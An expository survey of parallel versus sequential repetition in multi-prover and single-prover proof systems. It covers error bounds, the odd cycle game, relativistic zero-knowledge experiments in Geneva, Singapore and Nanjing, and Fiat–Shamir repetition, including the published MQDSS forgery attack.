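In Feige's game the provers still win each copy only half the time. In every game, provers win each copy of a batch with probability at most v, the value of the game. If a batch strategy won some copy with probability above v, two provers facing a single copy could sample the questions of the other copies together in advance and play that strategy with the real copy in that position. They would then win the single game with probability above v, which is impossible. So the provers lose each copy of a batch with probability at least ε, and on average they lose at least nε of the n copies.

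The provers can control where the losses fall. If several losses land in the same batch, more batches contain none, and the verifier accepts those. Playing each copy independently spreads the losses out, which lowers the provers' chance of winning every copy in a batch.

The CHSH game has the same weakness. Its value is 3/4, so provers who play two copies independently win both with probability at most 9/16. The best known joint strategy wins both with probability 5/8. Barak, Hardt and colleagues credit this result to Aaronson in *Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games*.

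### General bounds as numbers of copies

Verbitsky proved in 1994 that, for any game with value below 1, the error of a batch tends to zero as the number of copies grows. Raz then proved that the error falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the gap ε and on ℓ, the number of bits needed to write both provers' answers to one copy. Holenstein simplified the proof and improved the rate, and Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, improved it again for projection games. In these games, for any pair of questions and any answer from one designated prover, the verifier accepts at most one answer from the other.

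The table lists the number of copies that each bound gives for a target error δ. Each row has its own positive constant κ, which these statements leave unspecified.

| Arrangement | Games covered | Error after n copies is at most | Copies that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | All | (1 − ε)ⁿ | ln(1/δ)/ε |
| Batch, Raz | All | (1 − ε³²)^(κn/ℓ) | ℓ · ln(1/δ)/(κε³²) |
| Batch, Holenstein | All | (1 − ε³)^(κn/ℓ) | ℓ · ln(1/δ)/(κε³) |
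| Batch, Rao | Projection games | (1 − ε²)^(κn) | ln(1/δ)/(κε²) |

Every row depends on the target error in the same way, so the rows differ mainly in how fast the number of repetitions grows as the gap ε shrinks. Halving ε doubles the number of sequential repetitions, but it multiplies the number of parallel repetitions by 4 under Rao's bound, by 8 under Holenstein's and by about 4.3 billion under Raz's original one.

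According to *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026), Holenstein's bound is still the best for games in general. Nobody knows whether the cube in that bound is necessary. *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition* (Feige and Verbitsky) showed that some dependence on answer length is necessary. No fixed number of copies is enough to reduce the error from one constant to another in every game, so a verifier who knows only a game's value cannot tell how many copies to use. Rao's bound for projection games does not depend on answer length.

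### The colouring game as a batch

The four-vertex colouring game is a projection game. Prover 1 always loses if it gives both ends of its edge the same colour, so we can limit its answers to the six ordered pairs of different colours without changing the game's value. For each of these pairs, prover 2 has exactly one acceptable answer.

For projection games there is a bound with no unspecified constant. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that if a projection game has value at most v, the provers win all n copies of a batch with probability at most

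(2√v / (1 + v))^(n/2).

With v = 11/12, the fraction in brackets is 0.999054. Its natural logarithm is −0.000946, so each copy lowers the logarithm of the error bound by half of that, 0.000473. Dividing the natural logarithm of a million, 13.816, by this amount gives 29,206 copies for an error of one in a million, compared with 159 rounds in sequence. For a small gap ε and target error δ, the number of copies is about 16 · ln(1/δ)/ε², which is Rao's bound with an explicit constant.

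*A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* works out explicit constants for a version of Holenstein's theorem. With those constants, the general bound would be of little use here, because reaching the same target takes about 197 million copies.

Dinur and Steurer track a quantity related to the value, because adding a copy does not always lower the value itself. For the colouring game, suppose the verifier picks a vertex, picks two of its edges independently, and asks a different person about each edge. Both people use the same strategy, and they pass if they give the shared vertex the same colour. Their best chance of passing, w, lies between v² and v, and each added copy multiplies it by at most 2√v/(1 + v). Converting w back into a winning probability for the original game means taking a square root, which is why the exponent is n/2. In Feige's game, the corresponding quantity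 falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when the verifier adds a second copy, although the value stays at 1/2.

The next table compares the two arrangements for an error of one in a million, on both the small graph and the graph with 1,000 edges and one unavoidable clash. Message length is the number of bits the verifier sends to prover 1 at one time, with 3 bits per edge for the small graph and 10 for the large one.

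| | Rounds | Questions to both provers | Longest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four vertices, sequence | 159 | 318 | 3 bits |
| Four vertices, batch | 1 | 58,412 | 11 kilobytes |
| 1,000 edges, sequence | 27,625 | 55,250 | 10 bits |
| 1,000 edges, batch | 1 | 1.8 billion | 1.1 gigabytes |

For the small graph, a verifier with slow communication might prefer to send 11 kilobytes to avoid 158 rounds. For the large graph, the batch has 32,000 times as many copies as the sequence, and the provers and the verifier have to process them all.

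Parallel repetition needs far fewer extra copies when a single copy already has a small error. If v is 1/1,000, two sequential rounds reduce the error to one in a million, and Dinur and Steurer's formula gives 11 copies for a parallel batch to reach the same level. Before their work, nobody had proved that parallel repetition keeps reducing the value exponentially when it is already close to zero.

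### A guarantee is not the true need

Dinur and Steurer's theorem guarantees that 29,206 copies are enough. The provers can always play independently and win with probability vⁿ, so the batch needs at least 159 copies. The true requirement is somewhere between the two.

The formula is weakest for small batches. For 159 copies, it limits the provers' chance of winning every copy to about 93 per cent. The obvious limit is lower, at 92 per cent, because they must win the first copy to win them all. The formula improves on that limit only for batches of 184 copies or more.

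We can narrow the range much further for the CHSH game. Dinur and Steurer's general formula for projection games gives 2,681 copies for an error of one in a million, where a sequence takes 49 rounds. The joint strategy for pairs of copies shows that a batch needs at least 59. The semidefinite value, introduced by Feige and Lovász, gives a better upper limit. It is a more generous way of scoring a game, in which each answer can be an arrow of length 1 pointing in any direction instead of a 0 or 1, and two answers are scored by the angle between their arrows. The semidefinite value is never below the ordinary value, and it multiplies exactly in a batch. Barak and colleagues give it as about 0.8535 for CHSH, and 0.8535 to the power 88 is below one in a million, so 88 copies are enough. The true requirement is therefore between 59 and 88 copies, and the general formula overstates it at least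 thirtyfold.

A verifier who knows only that a game is a projection game with value v must still use the larger number or find a better proof for that game.

### The odd cycle game

Raz's *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* uses the odd cycle game to show that some games need about 1/ε² repetitions when run in parallel. Researchers had hoped for years to replace ε² by ε in the general bounds, which would have made parallel repetition as efficient as sequential repetition, up to a constant factor. The odd cycle game rules this out.

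The provers claim that a ring of m vertices, where m is odd, can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. This is false because colours that alternate around an odd ring must clash somewhere. Half the time, the verifier asks both provers about the same vertex and accepts if they agree. The other half, it asks them about two neighbouring vertices and accepts if they differ. If both provers use a colouring with a single clash, they lose only when the verifier asks about neighbours (probability 1/2) and picks the clashing edge (probability 1/m). They cannot do better, so the value is 1 − 1/(2m) and the gap is 1/(2m).

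If the provers use fixed colourings in n copies, their chance of losing at least one grows in proportion to n while that chance is small. Raz found a strategy for which it grows only in proportion to √n, so they win all n copies with probability at least 1 − O(√n)/m.

1. In every copy, a prover colours the ring alternately except for one clashing edge. Once the two provers agree on where the clash is, and it does not touch the vertices in question, they win the copy.
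2. Each prover prefers clashes far from its own vertex. It gives each edge a probability proportional to the square of its distance, so the edges next to the vertex are very unlikely.
3. The provers share a long random list, prepared in advance. Every entry contains a proposed clash for each of the n copies, together with a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Each prover goes down the list and stops at the first entry whose number is no larger than the probability that it gives to that whole set of clashes. It then answers all n questions with those colourings.

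The provers' vertices in any copy are the same or one step apart, so their probabilities are nearly equal and they usually stop at the same entry. When they do, they win all n copies unless a clash touches one of their vertices, which is unlikely. If they stop at different entries, they may lose many copies at once.

The square root comes from how hard it is to tell two similar distributions apart. Barak and colleagues explain this with two coins, one biased slightly towards heads and one slightly towards tails. After n tosses, the difference between the expected numbers of heads has grown by a factor of n, but the random variation in each count has grown by a factor of √n, so the coins are only about √n times easier to tell apart. The provers fail to coordinate about as often as an observer could tell their two distributions apart.

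Cheating across copies again works by concentrating the losses in fewer batches. The provers must lose at least n/(2m) copies per batch on average, but they lose any copies at all in only a fraction of order √n/m of batches. The batches with losses therefore contain, on average, at least on the order of √n lost copies.

For the odd cycle game, the vectors in the semidefinite value must make a half-turn over 2m steps, so each step can be off by an angle of only π/(2m). The semidefinite value is then cos²(π/(4m)), about 0.62/m² below 1, while the ordinary value is 1/(2m) below 1. Barak and colleagues proved that if the semidefinite value of a game of this type is above 1 − d, the provers can win n copies with probability above 1 − 4√(nd).

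For a ring of 1,001 vertices, that means the provers can win a batch of 1,000 copies at least 90 per cent of the time. They would win every round in a sequence of 1,000 only 61 per cent of the time. A sequence needs 27,652 rounds to reach an error of one in a million. A batch of 570,000 copies is not enough, because the provers can split it into 11 blocks and win them all with probability above one in a million. About 22.4 million copies are enough, since the semidefinite value multiplies across copies. The batch therefore needs at least 20 times as many copies as the sequence has rounds, and this factor grows in proportion to m.

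The odd cycle game is a projection game, so the power of ε in Rao's bound cannot be improved. Dinur and Steurer proved that in any projection game, as long as n is well below 1/ε², the provers lose at least one of the n repetitions with probability at least of order √n · ε. In this range, repetition is therefore not much less effective for any projection game than it is for the odd cycle game.

### Choosing questions that make batching cheaper

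The verifier can sometimes avoid the quadratic loss by changing how it draws the questions. In the odd cycle game, each prover always knows roughly where on the ring the other's vertex is, and the provers exploit this. If the questions are independent, neither prover knows anything about the other's question. For projection games with independent questions, Raz reports a bound of the form (1 − ε)^(κn), which matches sequential repetition up to a constant factor in the exponent. That factor can matter, since Feige's game has independent questions and its provers still halve the exponent.

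Dinur and Steurer describe a modification that works for any projection game. In the colouring game, the verifier would play as usual half the time. The other half, it would send prover 2 a dummy question whose only correct answer is 1, ask prover 1 about a random edge, and ignore prover 1's reply. This halves the gap, because the provers can pass every dummy copy. But prover 1 cannot tell which copies are dummies, so it cannot leave them out when it coordinates its answers across the batch, and prover 2 knows nothing about prover 1's edge in those copies. The modified game belongs to a class for which Dinur and Steurer prove that the number of copies grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The change removes a factor of thousands when the gap is 1/2,000, but it may not help when the gap is 1/12, since the constant in the bound can outweigh the saving.

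Moshkovitz, in *Parallel Repetition From Fortification*, takes a similar approach with a different transformation. After this transformation, the error of a batch falls as vⁿ, as it does in a sequence, apart from an extra term that the verifier can make arbitrarily small. Giving every copy its own pair of provers would also bring the error to vⁿ, without changing the questions.

### Thresholds, entanglement and more provers

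Rao also proved that the verifier can use a threshold rule with two provers, accepting a batch when enough copies pass. The probability that the provers' share of wins exceeds v by a margin t falls exponentially in t³n/ℓ. In a sequence the corresponding exponent is t²n, so a narrow margin again requires more copies in a batch. In Rao's example, the verifier accepts a batch of CHSH games if the provers win 80 per cent of the copies. Provers with a prearranged plan win about 75 per cent on average, and their chance of reaching 80 per cent shrinks exponentially with the size of the batch. Provers who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85 per cent and will almost always pass.

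Provers can also cheat by sharing entanglement, and the first general exponential bound for this case was proved in 2026. According to *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026), OpenAI proved that bound, in which the gap ε is raised to the thirteenth power. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) reduced the power to three, as in Holenstein's bound, and Jain gave a different proof of Song's rate. Here ε is one minus the highest probability with which entangled provers can pass a single check, and it can be much smaller than the gap for provers without entanglement. Whoever chooses the batch size therefore has to decide first whether to protect against entangled provers.

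Much less is known about three or more provers. Braverman and Minzer (2026, *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*) note that the best known result for general games is still only that the error tends to zero, which gives no useful batch size. Adding a third prover to strengthen a check can therefore leave the verifier without a usable guarantee for batches. They prove that the error decays exponentially for any number of provers when the verifier tests whether the answers add up to a required total.

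### Provers who leak a little

All these bounds assume that the provers exchange nothing after the questions arrive. If they exchange b bits during the batch, their chance of winning rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ, because provers who exchange nothing could guess all b bits correctly in advance with probability 1/2ᵇ. Suruga uses this argument as a starting point.

For the four-vertex game, making up for one leaked bit takes about 1,465 extra parallel copies under Dinur and Steurer's bound, or 8 extra rounds if the game is repeated sequentially.

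If the provers leak a fixed number of bits per copy, the guessing argument soon becomes useless, because the leakage from a large batch outweighs the gain from repetition. For every game in which each pair of questions has a winning pair of answers, Suruga found the exact leakage rate at which repetition stops protecting against cheating. This rate equals the least information, averaged over the questions, that two provers must reveal to each other about their questions to play one copy without ever losing. The provers' chance of winning the whole batch still falls exponentially with its size below that rate, but they can win almost every time above it.

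## A measured case: half a million rounds between separated provers

The speed of light can stop two distant provers from communicating during a round, as in a Bell test. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2021) used this limit to run the rounds of a two-prover colouring check sequentially in Geneva.

The verifier had two stations, one beside each prover, and both stations sent their questions at the same moment. If each station receives its answer before light could cross the distance between the stations, neither answer can depend on the other prover's question. Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues (2019) point out in *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* that this holds wherever the provers really are.

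### The Geneva check

The provers want to prove that three colours are enough for a graph with 588 vertices and 1,097 edges, without revealing a colouring. They number the colours 0, 1 and 2. For each round, they shuffle the colours at random and give every vertex two labels that add up to its colour modulo 3. Either label alone is random and reveals nothing about the colour.

1. Each station sends its prover an edge and a bit. The bit selects the first or second label, and the prover returns that label for both ends of the edge.
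2. In one round out of five, the stations send the same edge with opposite bits. Adding the labels gives the colours of the two ends, which must differ.
3. In the other rounds, the stations send the same bit with edges that share a vertex. The provers must give the same label for that vertex.

A prover cannot tell which test it faces. If its labels are always consistent, they define a colouring, and if the claim is false, at least one edge has the same colour at both ends. The stations run the colour test on that edge with probability 1/(5|E|), where |E| is the number of edges. The soundness error of one round is therefore at most 1 − 1/(5|E|), and 5|E|k rounds in sequence reduce it to e⁻ᵏ. Alikhani and colleagues chose k = 100, which takes 548,500 rounds and gives an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

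That figure comes from the proof. The experiment used equipment that implemented honest provers, and tested whether they could answer quickly enough. The proof covers only provers without entanglement, and Alikhani and colleagues did not know whether entangled provers could cheat.

### What sets the distance and what sets the total time

The response time sets the minimum distance between the stations. In the first Geneva experiment, satellite clocks synchronised the stations, and an exchange took up to 840 nanoseconds, including the clocks' imprecision. Light covers about 250 metres in that time, and the stations were 390 metres apart. In the second, an optical fibre synchronised them more precisely and cut the time to 192 nanoseconds, which allowed a distance of 60 metres. Working out an answer took 8 nanoseconds, and most of the rest was delay in the optical links. Alikhani and colleagues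 think that faster hardware could bring the stations to within about a metre apart.

The repetition rate sets the total time. At 60 metres the stations started a round every 2 microseconds, so half a million rounds took about a second. Each exchange took less than a tenth of that interval. A faster response would have allowed a shorter distance but would not have shortened the whole check.

In *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Ma, Kon and colleagues (2025) shortened the interval to 62 nanoseconds at JPMorganChase in Singapore. They ran 600,000 rounds in 0.037 seconds, less than 3 per cent of the 1.37 seconds that the whole procedure took. Preparing the data took 0.42 seconds and checking the answers took 0.11, and they identify handling network packets as the main bottleneck.

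Ma and colleagues allowed up to 100 nanoseconds for a reply, but the interval between questions was so short that a cheating prover could wait for the next question before answering the current one. The errors then need not multiply. A longer interval would prevent this and add little time, since 600,000 rounds at 100 nanoseconds each take only 0.06 seconds.

| | Geneva, long | Geneva, short | Singapore | Nanjing |
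|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 548,500 | 548,500 | 600,000 | 219,400 |
| Distance between stations | 390 m | 60 m | 40 m | 300 m |
| Longest response time | 840 ns | 192 ns | 100 ns (limit) | 880 ns |
| Interval between rounds | 3.3 µs | 2 µs | 62 ns | 1 µs |
| Time for all rounds | about 2 s | about 1 s | 0.037 s | 0.22 s |

### A better round in Nanjing

The Nanjing experiment used a different check, which Weng, Li and colleagues designed to withstand entangled provers (*Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, 2026). The graph again had 588 vertices and 1,097 edges. All the arithmetic uses a finite number system with about |E|² elements, here roughly 1.2 million.

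1. Before the round, the provers shuffle the colours and agree on a random mask b for every vertex.
2. Station 1 sends prover 1 a random non-zero number x for every vertex. Prover 1 replies with a = x · y − b for each, where y is the vertex's colour. The mask hides the colour.
3. At the same time, station 2 sends prover 2 a random edge, and prover 2 reveals the colours and masks of its two ends.
4. The stations accept if the colours differ and x · y = a + b at both ends.

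Every round tests both the colours and the consistency of the answers, whereas a round in Geneva tests only one. If both ends of the edge have the same colour, the provers have to change one of the colours after prover 1 has committed to it. Prover 2 would then need the right mask for the new colour. If it knew the right masks for two different colours of the same vertex, it could subtract them to find x, which station 2 never sent it. Weng and colleagues show that even with entanglement the provers succeed only slightly more than half the time. The gap of a single round is therefore about 1/(2|E|), and 2|E|k rounds are enough, or 219,400 for k = 100.

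The earlier design that was secure against entangled provers adds a third prover to the Geneva check. This prover receives the same question as one of the other two, chosen at random, and must give the same answer. Entanglement between two particles limits how strongly either can be entangled with a third, which makes it hard for cheating provers to match their answers. But the proof requires (11|E|)⁴k rounds, about 2 × 10¹⁸, which would take 67,000 years at Nanjing's rate.

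The fourth power comes from a general lemma that Crépeau and colleagues use to turn a guarantee against ordinary provers into one against entangled provers. The lemma divides the gap for ordinary provers by a multiple of the number of possible questions and squares the result. That gap shrinks as 1/|E| and the number of questions grows as |E|, so the gap for entangled provers is of order 1/|E|⁴. No known cheating strategy requires so many rounds, and better proofs have already lowered the number. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis that reduces it to about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for a graph of this size, which would still take their equipment around 1,700 years.

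Redesigning the round reduced the number of repetitions needed by a factor of about ten trillion. Batching could not have done this, because it reduces the number of rounds but not the number of copies. Even if a batch's error were exactly the product of its copies' errors, sending 2 × 10¹⁸ copies over the Geneva links would take more than 400 years.

The guarantee for the Nanjing check is narrower than its description suggests. Its soundness proof assumes that the provers start each round from one fixed colouring and use entanglement only to change the colours of a bad edge. Weng and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a valid proof of three-colourability is, by definition, an ordinary colouring. But soundness has to hold against any cheating strategy, and an entangled strategy need not correspond to a single colouring. Crépeau and colleagues note that entangled provers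 can win a simpler colouring game every time on some graphs that are not three-colourable. This is not an attack on the Nanjing check, but the soundness proof doesn't cover such strategies.

Ma and colleagues proved security against all entangled strategies for another two-prover check, a variant of the Geneva check that uses an enlarged graph. Its proven gap is only of order 1/|E|⁸, so the check is impractical.

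### Randomness as a second cost

The provers need new shared randomness in every round, because reusing it would let the verifier combine answers and learn the colouring. They have to store all the randomness before they separate.

In Geneva, a new random label for each of the 588 vertices in every round would have taken about 64 megabytes, twice the flash memory on a prover's board. Only four labels matter in any round, but neither prover knows which vertices the other will receive. Alikhani and colleagues therefore used an error-correcting code that gives each vertex a fixed list of 13 digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The provers drew one random list of the same length for each round. Multiplying the two lists digit by digit and adding the results gives the vertex's random label. The code ensures that any four labels are independent. This cut the provers' randomness to about 23 bits per round, or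 1.6 megabytes in total.

The Nanjing check uses far more randomness because it needs a mask and a random x for every vertex. Weng and colleagues' formula gives about 23,800 bits per round for provers and verifier together, against about 45 in Geneva. They put the total at 431 megabytes, but their formula gives that figure only with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, which measure the randomness in bits, the total is about 650 megabytes. The Nanjing check needs 60 per cent fewer rounds than the Geneva one, but each round uses about 500 times as much randomness.

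### What a single batch would require

The Geneva check is not a projection game, because for most pairs of questions the verifier accepts several answers from one prover for each answer from the other. A single batch would therefore have to rely on the general parallel bound, in which the number of copies grows with 1/ε³. With explicit constants, that bound gave 197 million copies for the four-vertex game at a target error of one in a million. The Geneva check's gap is 457 times smaller than that game's, which multiplies the number of copies by about 95 million. Its lower target error multiplies the number by another 7.2, and its longer answers by about 1.5. The total is roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ copies, compared with 548,500 rounds in sequence.

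A batch also takes longer to send, so the stations must be farther apart. Station 2's first question leaves at the start of the batch, and prover 1 must finish answering before it can learn that question. The stations must therefore be at least as far apart as light travels while a station sends all its questions and receives all the answers. In Geneva, one copy takes about 12 bits for the question and 4 for the answer. At the links' speed of 2.5 gigabits per second, each extra copy adds 6.4 nanoseconds, which adds 1.9 metres to the required distance.

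The table gives the time and distance for three possible batch sizes, ignoring the fixed delays in the hardware.

| Assumption about the error | Copies | Time to send and answer | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplies as in a sequence (unproven) | 548,500 | 3.5 milliseconds | 1,050 km |
| It obeys the projection-game formula (which does not apply here) | 48 billion | 5 minutes | 92 million km |
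| It obeys the general bound | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 42 years | 42 light-years |

In the best case, the batch would save only about a second and require stations 1,050 kilometres apart instead of 60 metres. The other two cases are much slower than the sequence they would replace. Faster links would reduce the distances in proportion, but even with a link a thousand times faster, transmission would take about two weeks under the general bound.

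Running a few copies per round would be more realistic, since ten at a time would add only about 17 metres to the distance. Crépeau and colleagues suggest something similar for the three-prover version, but they do not know how the error falls when only a few copies run in parallel. A verifier who wants a proven guarantee therefore cannot rely on this approach to reduce the number of rounds.

Message length matters for a single copy too. Crépeau and colleagues discuss an earlier check in which the provers claim to know a loop through every vertex of a graph. With 500 vertices, one prover has to send about 50 million bits before the verifier can reveal its choice. At a terabit per second that takes 50 microseconds, during which light travels 15 kilometres. Crépeau and colleagues estimate that the provers would have to be at least 100 kilometres apart. The required distance grows with the square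 of the number of vertices in that check, but only with the logarithm in theirs.

### Keeping the colouring secret

The Geneva and Nanjing checks are both zero-knowledge, which means that even a dishonest verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. To prove this, cryptographers describe an efficient algorithm, the simulator, that produces conversations without knowing the provers' secret. If nobody can efficiently tell these from real conversations, the verifier could have produced everything it saw without the provers. In one round of the Geneva check, a verifier can learn at most two different random colours at the ends of an edge, which it could easily have made up.

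The simpler colouring game on four vertices does not have this property. On a larger graph, a dishonest verifier could ask the provers about two non-adjacent vertices and learn whether those vertices have the same colour. By repeating this, it could reconstruct the whole colouring.

Sequential repetition preserves zero knowledge only under a suitable definition. A dishonest verifier can use what it learned in one copy to choose its questions in the next. The original definition considered only verifiers that start with no information beyond the claim. Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, constructed a protocol that meets this definition but stops being zero-knowledge when repeated in sequence.

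The stronger definition, auxiliary-input zero knowledge, lets the verifier start with any extra information and gives the simulator the same information. Goldreich and Krawczyk credit Goldreich and Oren with the proof that sequential repetition preserves this property. Block (2026) outlines the argument in *Lecture 14*. The simulator first produces a conversation for copy 1, then treats it as part of the verifier's extra information when simulating copy 2, and so on until the last copy.

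This method does not work for a batch, as the single-prover protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson shows. The prover locks each vertex's colour in a cryptographic commitment, the verifier names an edge, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. The simulator has no valid colouring, so it guesses the edge and gives its two ends different colours. If the verifier names another edge, the simulator starts again with a new guess. Simulating one copy of the 1,097-edge graph takes about 1,097 attempts on average. In a batch, the simulator must guess the edges in all the copies at once, so ten copies take about 10³⁰ attempts.

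Goldreich and Krawczyk ruled out a large class of cleverer simulators that might have avoided this. These "black-box" simulators can run the verifier's program but not examine how it works. They proved that a three-message proof with negligible error can have a black-box simulator only if an efficient randomised algorithm can decide the claim without a prover. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist for three-colouring. The result left open whether another kind of simulator could work for the parallel protocol.

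Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, answered this for a natural version of the protocol, in which the prover commits to colours by encrypting them. Assuming that learning with errors, a standard problem in lattice cryptography, is hard, they proved that the parallel protocol is not zero-knowledge once there are enough copies to make the soundness error negligible. Their result leaves a very small range of batch sizes undecided and does not rule out a specially designed commitment scheme that would preserve zero knowledge. More generally, *Composition of zero-knowledge proofs with efficient provers* shows that, under a different cryptographic assumption, just two parallel copies can break auxiliary-input zero knowledge, even when the honest prover needs only limited computing power.

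The verifier can avoid the problem with a little more interaction. In a related single-prover protocol that Block describes, the prover first sends a set-up value, which the verifier uses to commit to all its questions. The prover then sends its own commitments, and only afterward does the verifier open the questions. This adds two messages, regardless of how many copies the batch contains.

Two-prover checks may not need this remedy. Weng and colleagues point out that their simulator never has to guess, because it plays both provers and is not bound by the speed of light. It can wait for station 2's edge and then choose masks that fit any two different colours. It could do this separately for every copy in a batch, so the reason single-prover batching fails does not seem to apply. In *Two Prover Protocols*, Feige and Kilian proved that parallel repetition reduces the error for one class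 of two-prover checks, and obtained one-round zero-knowledge proofs with an error below any chosen constant. For a check like Geneva's, the main obstacles to batching are therefore the number of copies and the distance between the stations.

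## When a hash function replaces the verifier's rounds

In the Geneva and Nanjing checks, the provers had to answer live because the verifier drew each question at the last moment. If there is a single prover and the verifier's messages are only random coin tosses, the prover can produce the whole conversation alone and send it as one document. The challenges then come from a hash function, a public function that turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can predict the string without computing it. Fiat and Shamir (1987) introduced this method, now called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in *How To Prove Yourself*.

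### How the transformation works

Fiat and Shamir started from a live check in which a smart card proves its owner's identity. In each copy, the card sends a first message, the verifier replies with k random bits, called the challenge, and the card computes a response from the challenge and k secret numbers. A forger without the secrets can prepare a first message that works for one particular challenge, so it passes a copy with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The verifier's bits contain no information. They prevent cheating only because the card cannot predict them, so a hash function can supply them instead:

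1. The prover writes its first message.
2. It hashes the claim together with that message and uses the result as the challenge.
3. It computes its response, as it would in a live exchange.
4. If the protocol has further challenges, it gets each one by hashing the whole conversation so far.
5. It sends the finished conversation. The verifier recomputes every hash and checks the responses by the usual rules.

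To sign a document, the prover includes the document's text in the hash. The prover must still choose each message before learning the challenge, because changing the message changes the hash.

But the prover now sees each challenge before anyone else does. If the challenge doesn't suit it, it can change its message and hash again. For a live identity check, Fiat and Shamir thought a soundness error of one in a million was low enough, because a forger who fails loses at least the card. At $1 a card, each success would cost about $1 million. A forger of signatures loses nothing by failing in private, so for signatures Fiat and Shamir raised the total number of challenge bits from 20 to at least 72.

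### Forty copies in sequence and in a batch

Suppose a single-prover check has a soundness error of 1/2 and the verifier wants 40 copies. In a live exchange, the error is 1/2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, whether the copies run in sequence or as a batch, by the product rule for single provers. When a hash function replaces the verifier's rounds, the batch is far safer than the sequence.

In a hashed sequence, the cheater tries different first messages for copy 1 until the hash gives a challenge it can answer, which takes two attempts on average. It then leaves copy 1 unchanged and does the same for copy 2 and each later copy, so all 40 copies take about 80 hash calls.

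In a hashed batch, the prover writes the first messages of all 40 copies, and one hash supplies all 40 challenges. Changing any first message redraws every challenge, so a cheating prover cannot keep the favorable ones. It needs all 40 to be favorable at once, which takes about 2⁴⁰ hash calls on average. At a million calls a second, forging the sequence takes less than a thousandth of a second, and forging the batch takes nearly 13 days. For n copies with error s, forging takes an average of n/s calls for the sequence and 1/sⁿ for the batch.

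Hashing the entire history each time does not protect sequential repetition, as Yael Kalai explained in an MIT lecture. The cheater can still try new first messages for the current copy until it gets a good challenge, without changing the challenges in earlier copies.

The difference is even greater when one copy rarely catches a cheater. In the single-prover colouring protocol, each challenge names an edge. If the cheater's graph has 1,097 edges and one unavoidable clash, the cheater fails a copy with probability 1/1,097, and the verifier needs about 97,300 copies to bring the live error down to 2⁻¹²⁸. In a hashed sequence of that length, the challenge would land on the clashing edge only about 89 times, and the cheater would redo the copy each time. Cheating in a hashed batch of the same size would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

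Repeating the check sequentially with a live verifier preserves zero knowledge, which parallel repetition can lose. Fiat and Shamir point out that a secure signature scheme cannot be zero-knowledge in this sense anyway. If everyone can recognise a valid signature and nobody can forge one, the verifier could not have produced it alone. They argue instead that existing signatures don't help a forger make new ones, as long as factoring large numbers is hard.

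All these counts treat the hash function as perfectly random. Real hash functions are not, and cryptographers have built protocols that are sound in a live exchange but insecure whichever real hash function replaces the verifier.

### Copies with two challenges

A batch loses some of its protection if each copy has a second challenge, because the prover can retry the first set of challenges until they are favorable before it computes the second. Kales and Zaverucha (2019), in *Forgery Attacks on MQDSSv2.0*, used this weakness to attack MQDSS, a signature scheme then in the second round of a competition for quantum-resistant cryptography run by NIST, the US standards agency.

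Each copy of the check behind MQDSS has five messages. The prover sends a first message, receives a challenge with 31 possible values, responds, receives a one-bit challenge, and responds again. A cheater who guesses either challenge correctly passes the copy, so the soundness error is 1/31 + (30/31)(1/2) = 16/31. In a live exchange, 135 copies, the number the designers chose, would bring the error below 2⁻¹²⁸. When a hash function supplies the challenges instead, a forger works in two phases.

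1. It picks one of the 31 values as its guess for every copy and prepares its first messages to fit. It then varies a random number that goes into the hash until at least 41 of the 135 first challenges match the guess. A typical attempt matches only about four.
2. The 41 matching copies will now pass whatever the second challenge is. For the other 94, the forger guesses the second bit and writes a response that fits the guess. It hashes the result and tries new guesses until all 94 bits are right.

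Requiring 41 matches minimizes the total work, at about 2⁹⁵ hash calls, eight billion times fewer than the intended 2¹²⁸. Requiring more would make the first phase too slow, and requiring fewer would leave too many bits to guess in the second. Kales and Zaverucha tested the attack on a version with 40 copies, and ten forgeries took between 1 and 12 minutes each on a desktop computer. The table gives their estimates for the full versions.

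| Intended hash calls for a forgery | Copies chosen | Hash calls with the attack | Copies needed to resist it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 135 | 2⁹⁵ | 184 |
| 2¹⁹² | 202 | 2¹⁴¹ | 277 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 268 | 2¹⁸⁰ | 370 |

The designers confirmed the attack the next day. MQDSS had a valid security proof, but it was too loose to guarantee security with 135 copies. The designers had assumed that the looseness came from the proof method and did not correspond to any real attack, so they had based the number of copies on the live soundness error alone. Kales and Zaverucha (2020) generalized the attack in a longer paper, *An Attack on Some Signature Schemes Constructed from Five-Pass Identification Schemes*, and found that it also works on another scheme, PKP-DSS.

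Allowing for the known attack may not be enough if the challenges have extra structure. The designers of CROSS, another five-message signature scheme, allowed for it when they chose the scheme's parameters. To keep signatures short, they also fixed how many of the second challenge bits are ones, since a one needs a shorter response. In one version, 938 of the 960 bits are ones. A forger could guess where the 22 zeros are, but each misplaced zero makes two of the guessed bits wrong.

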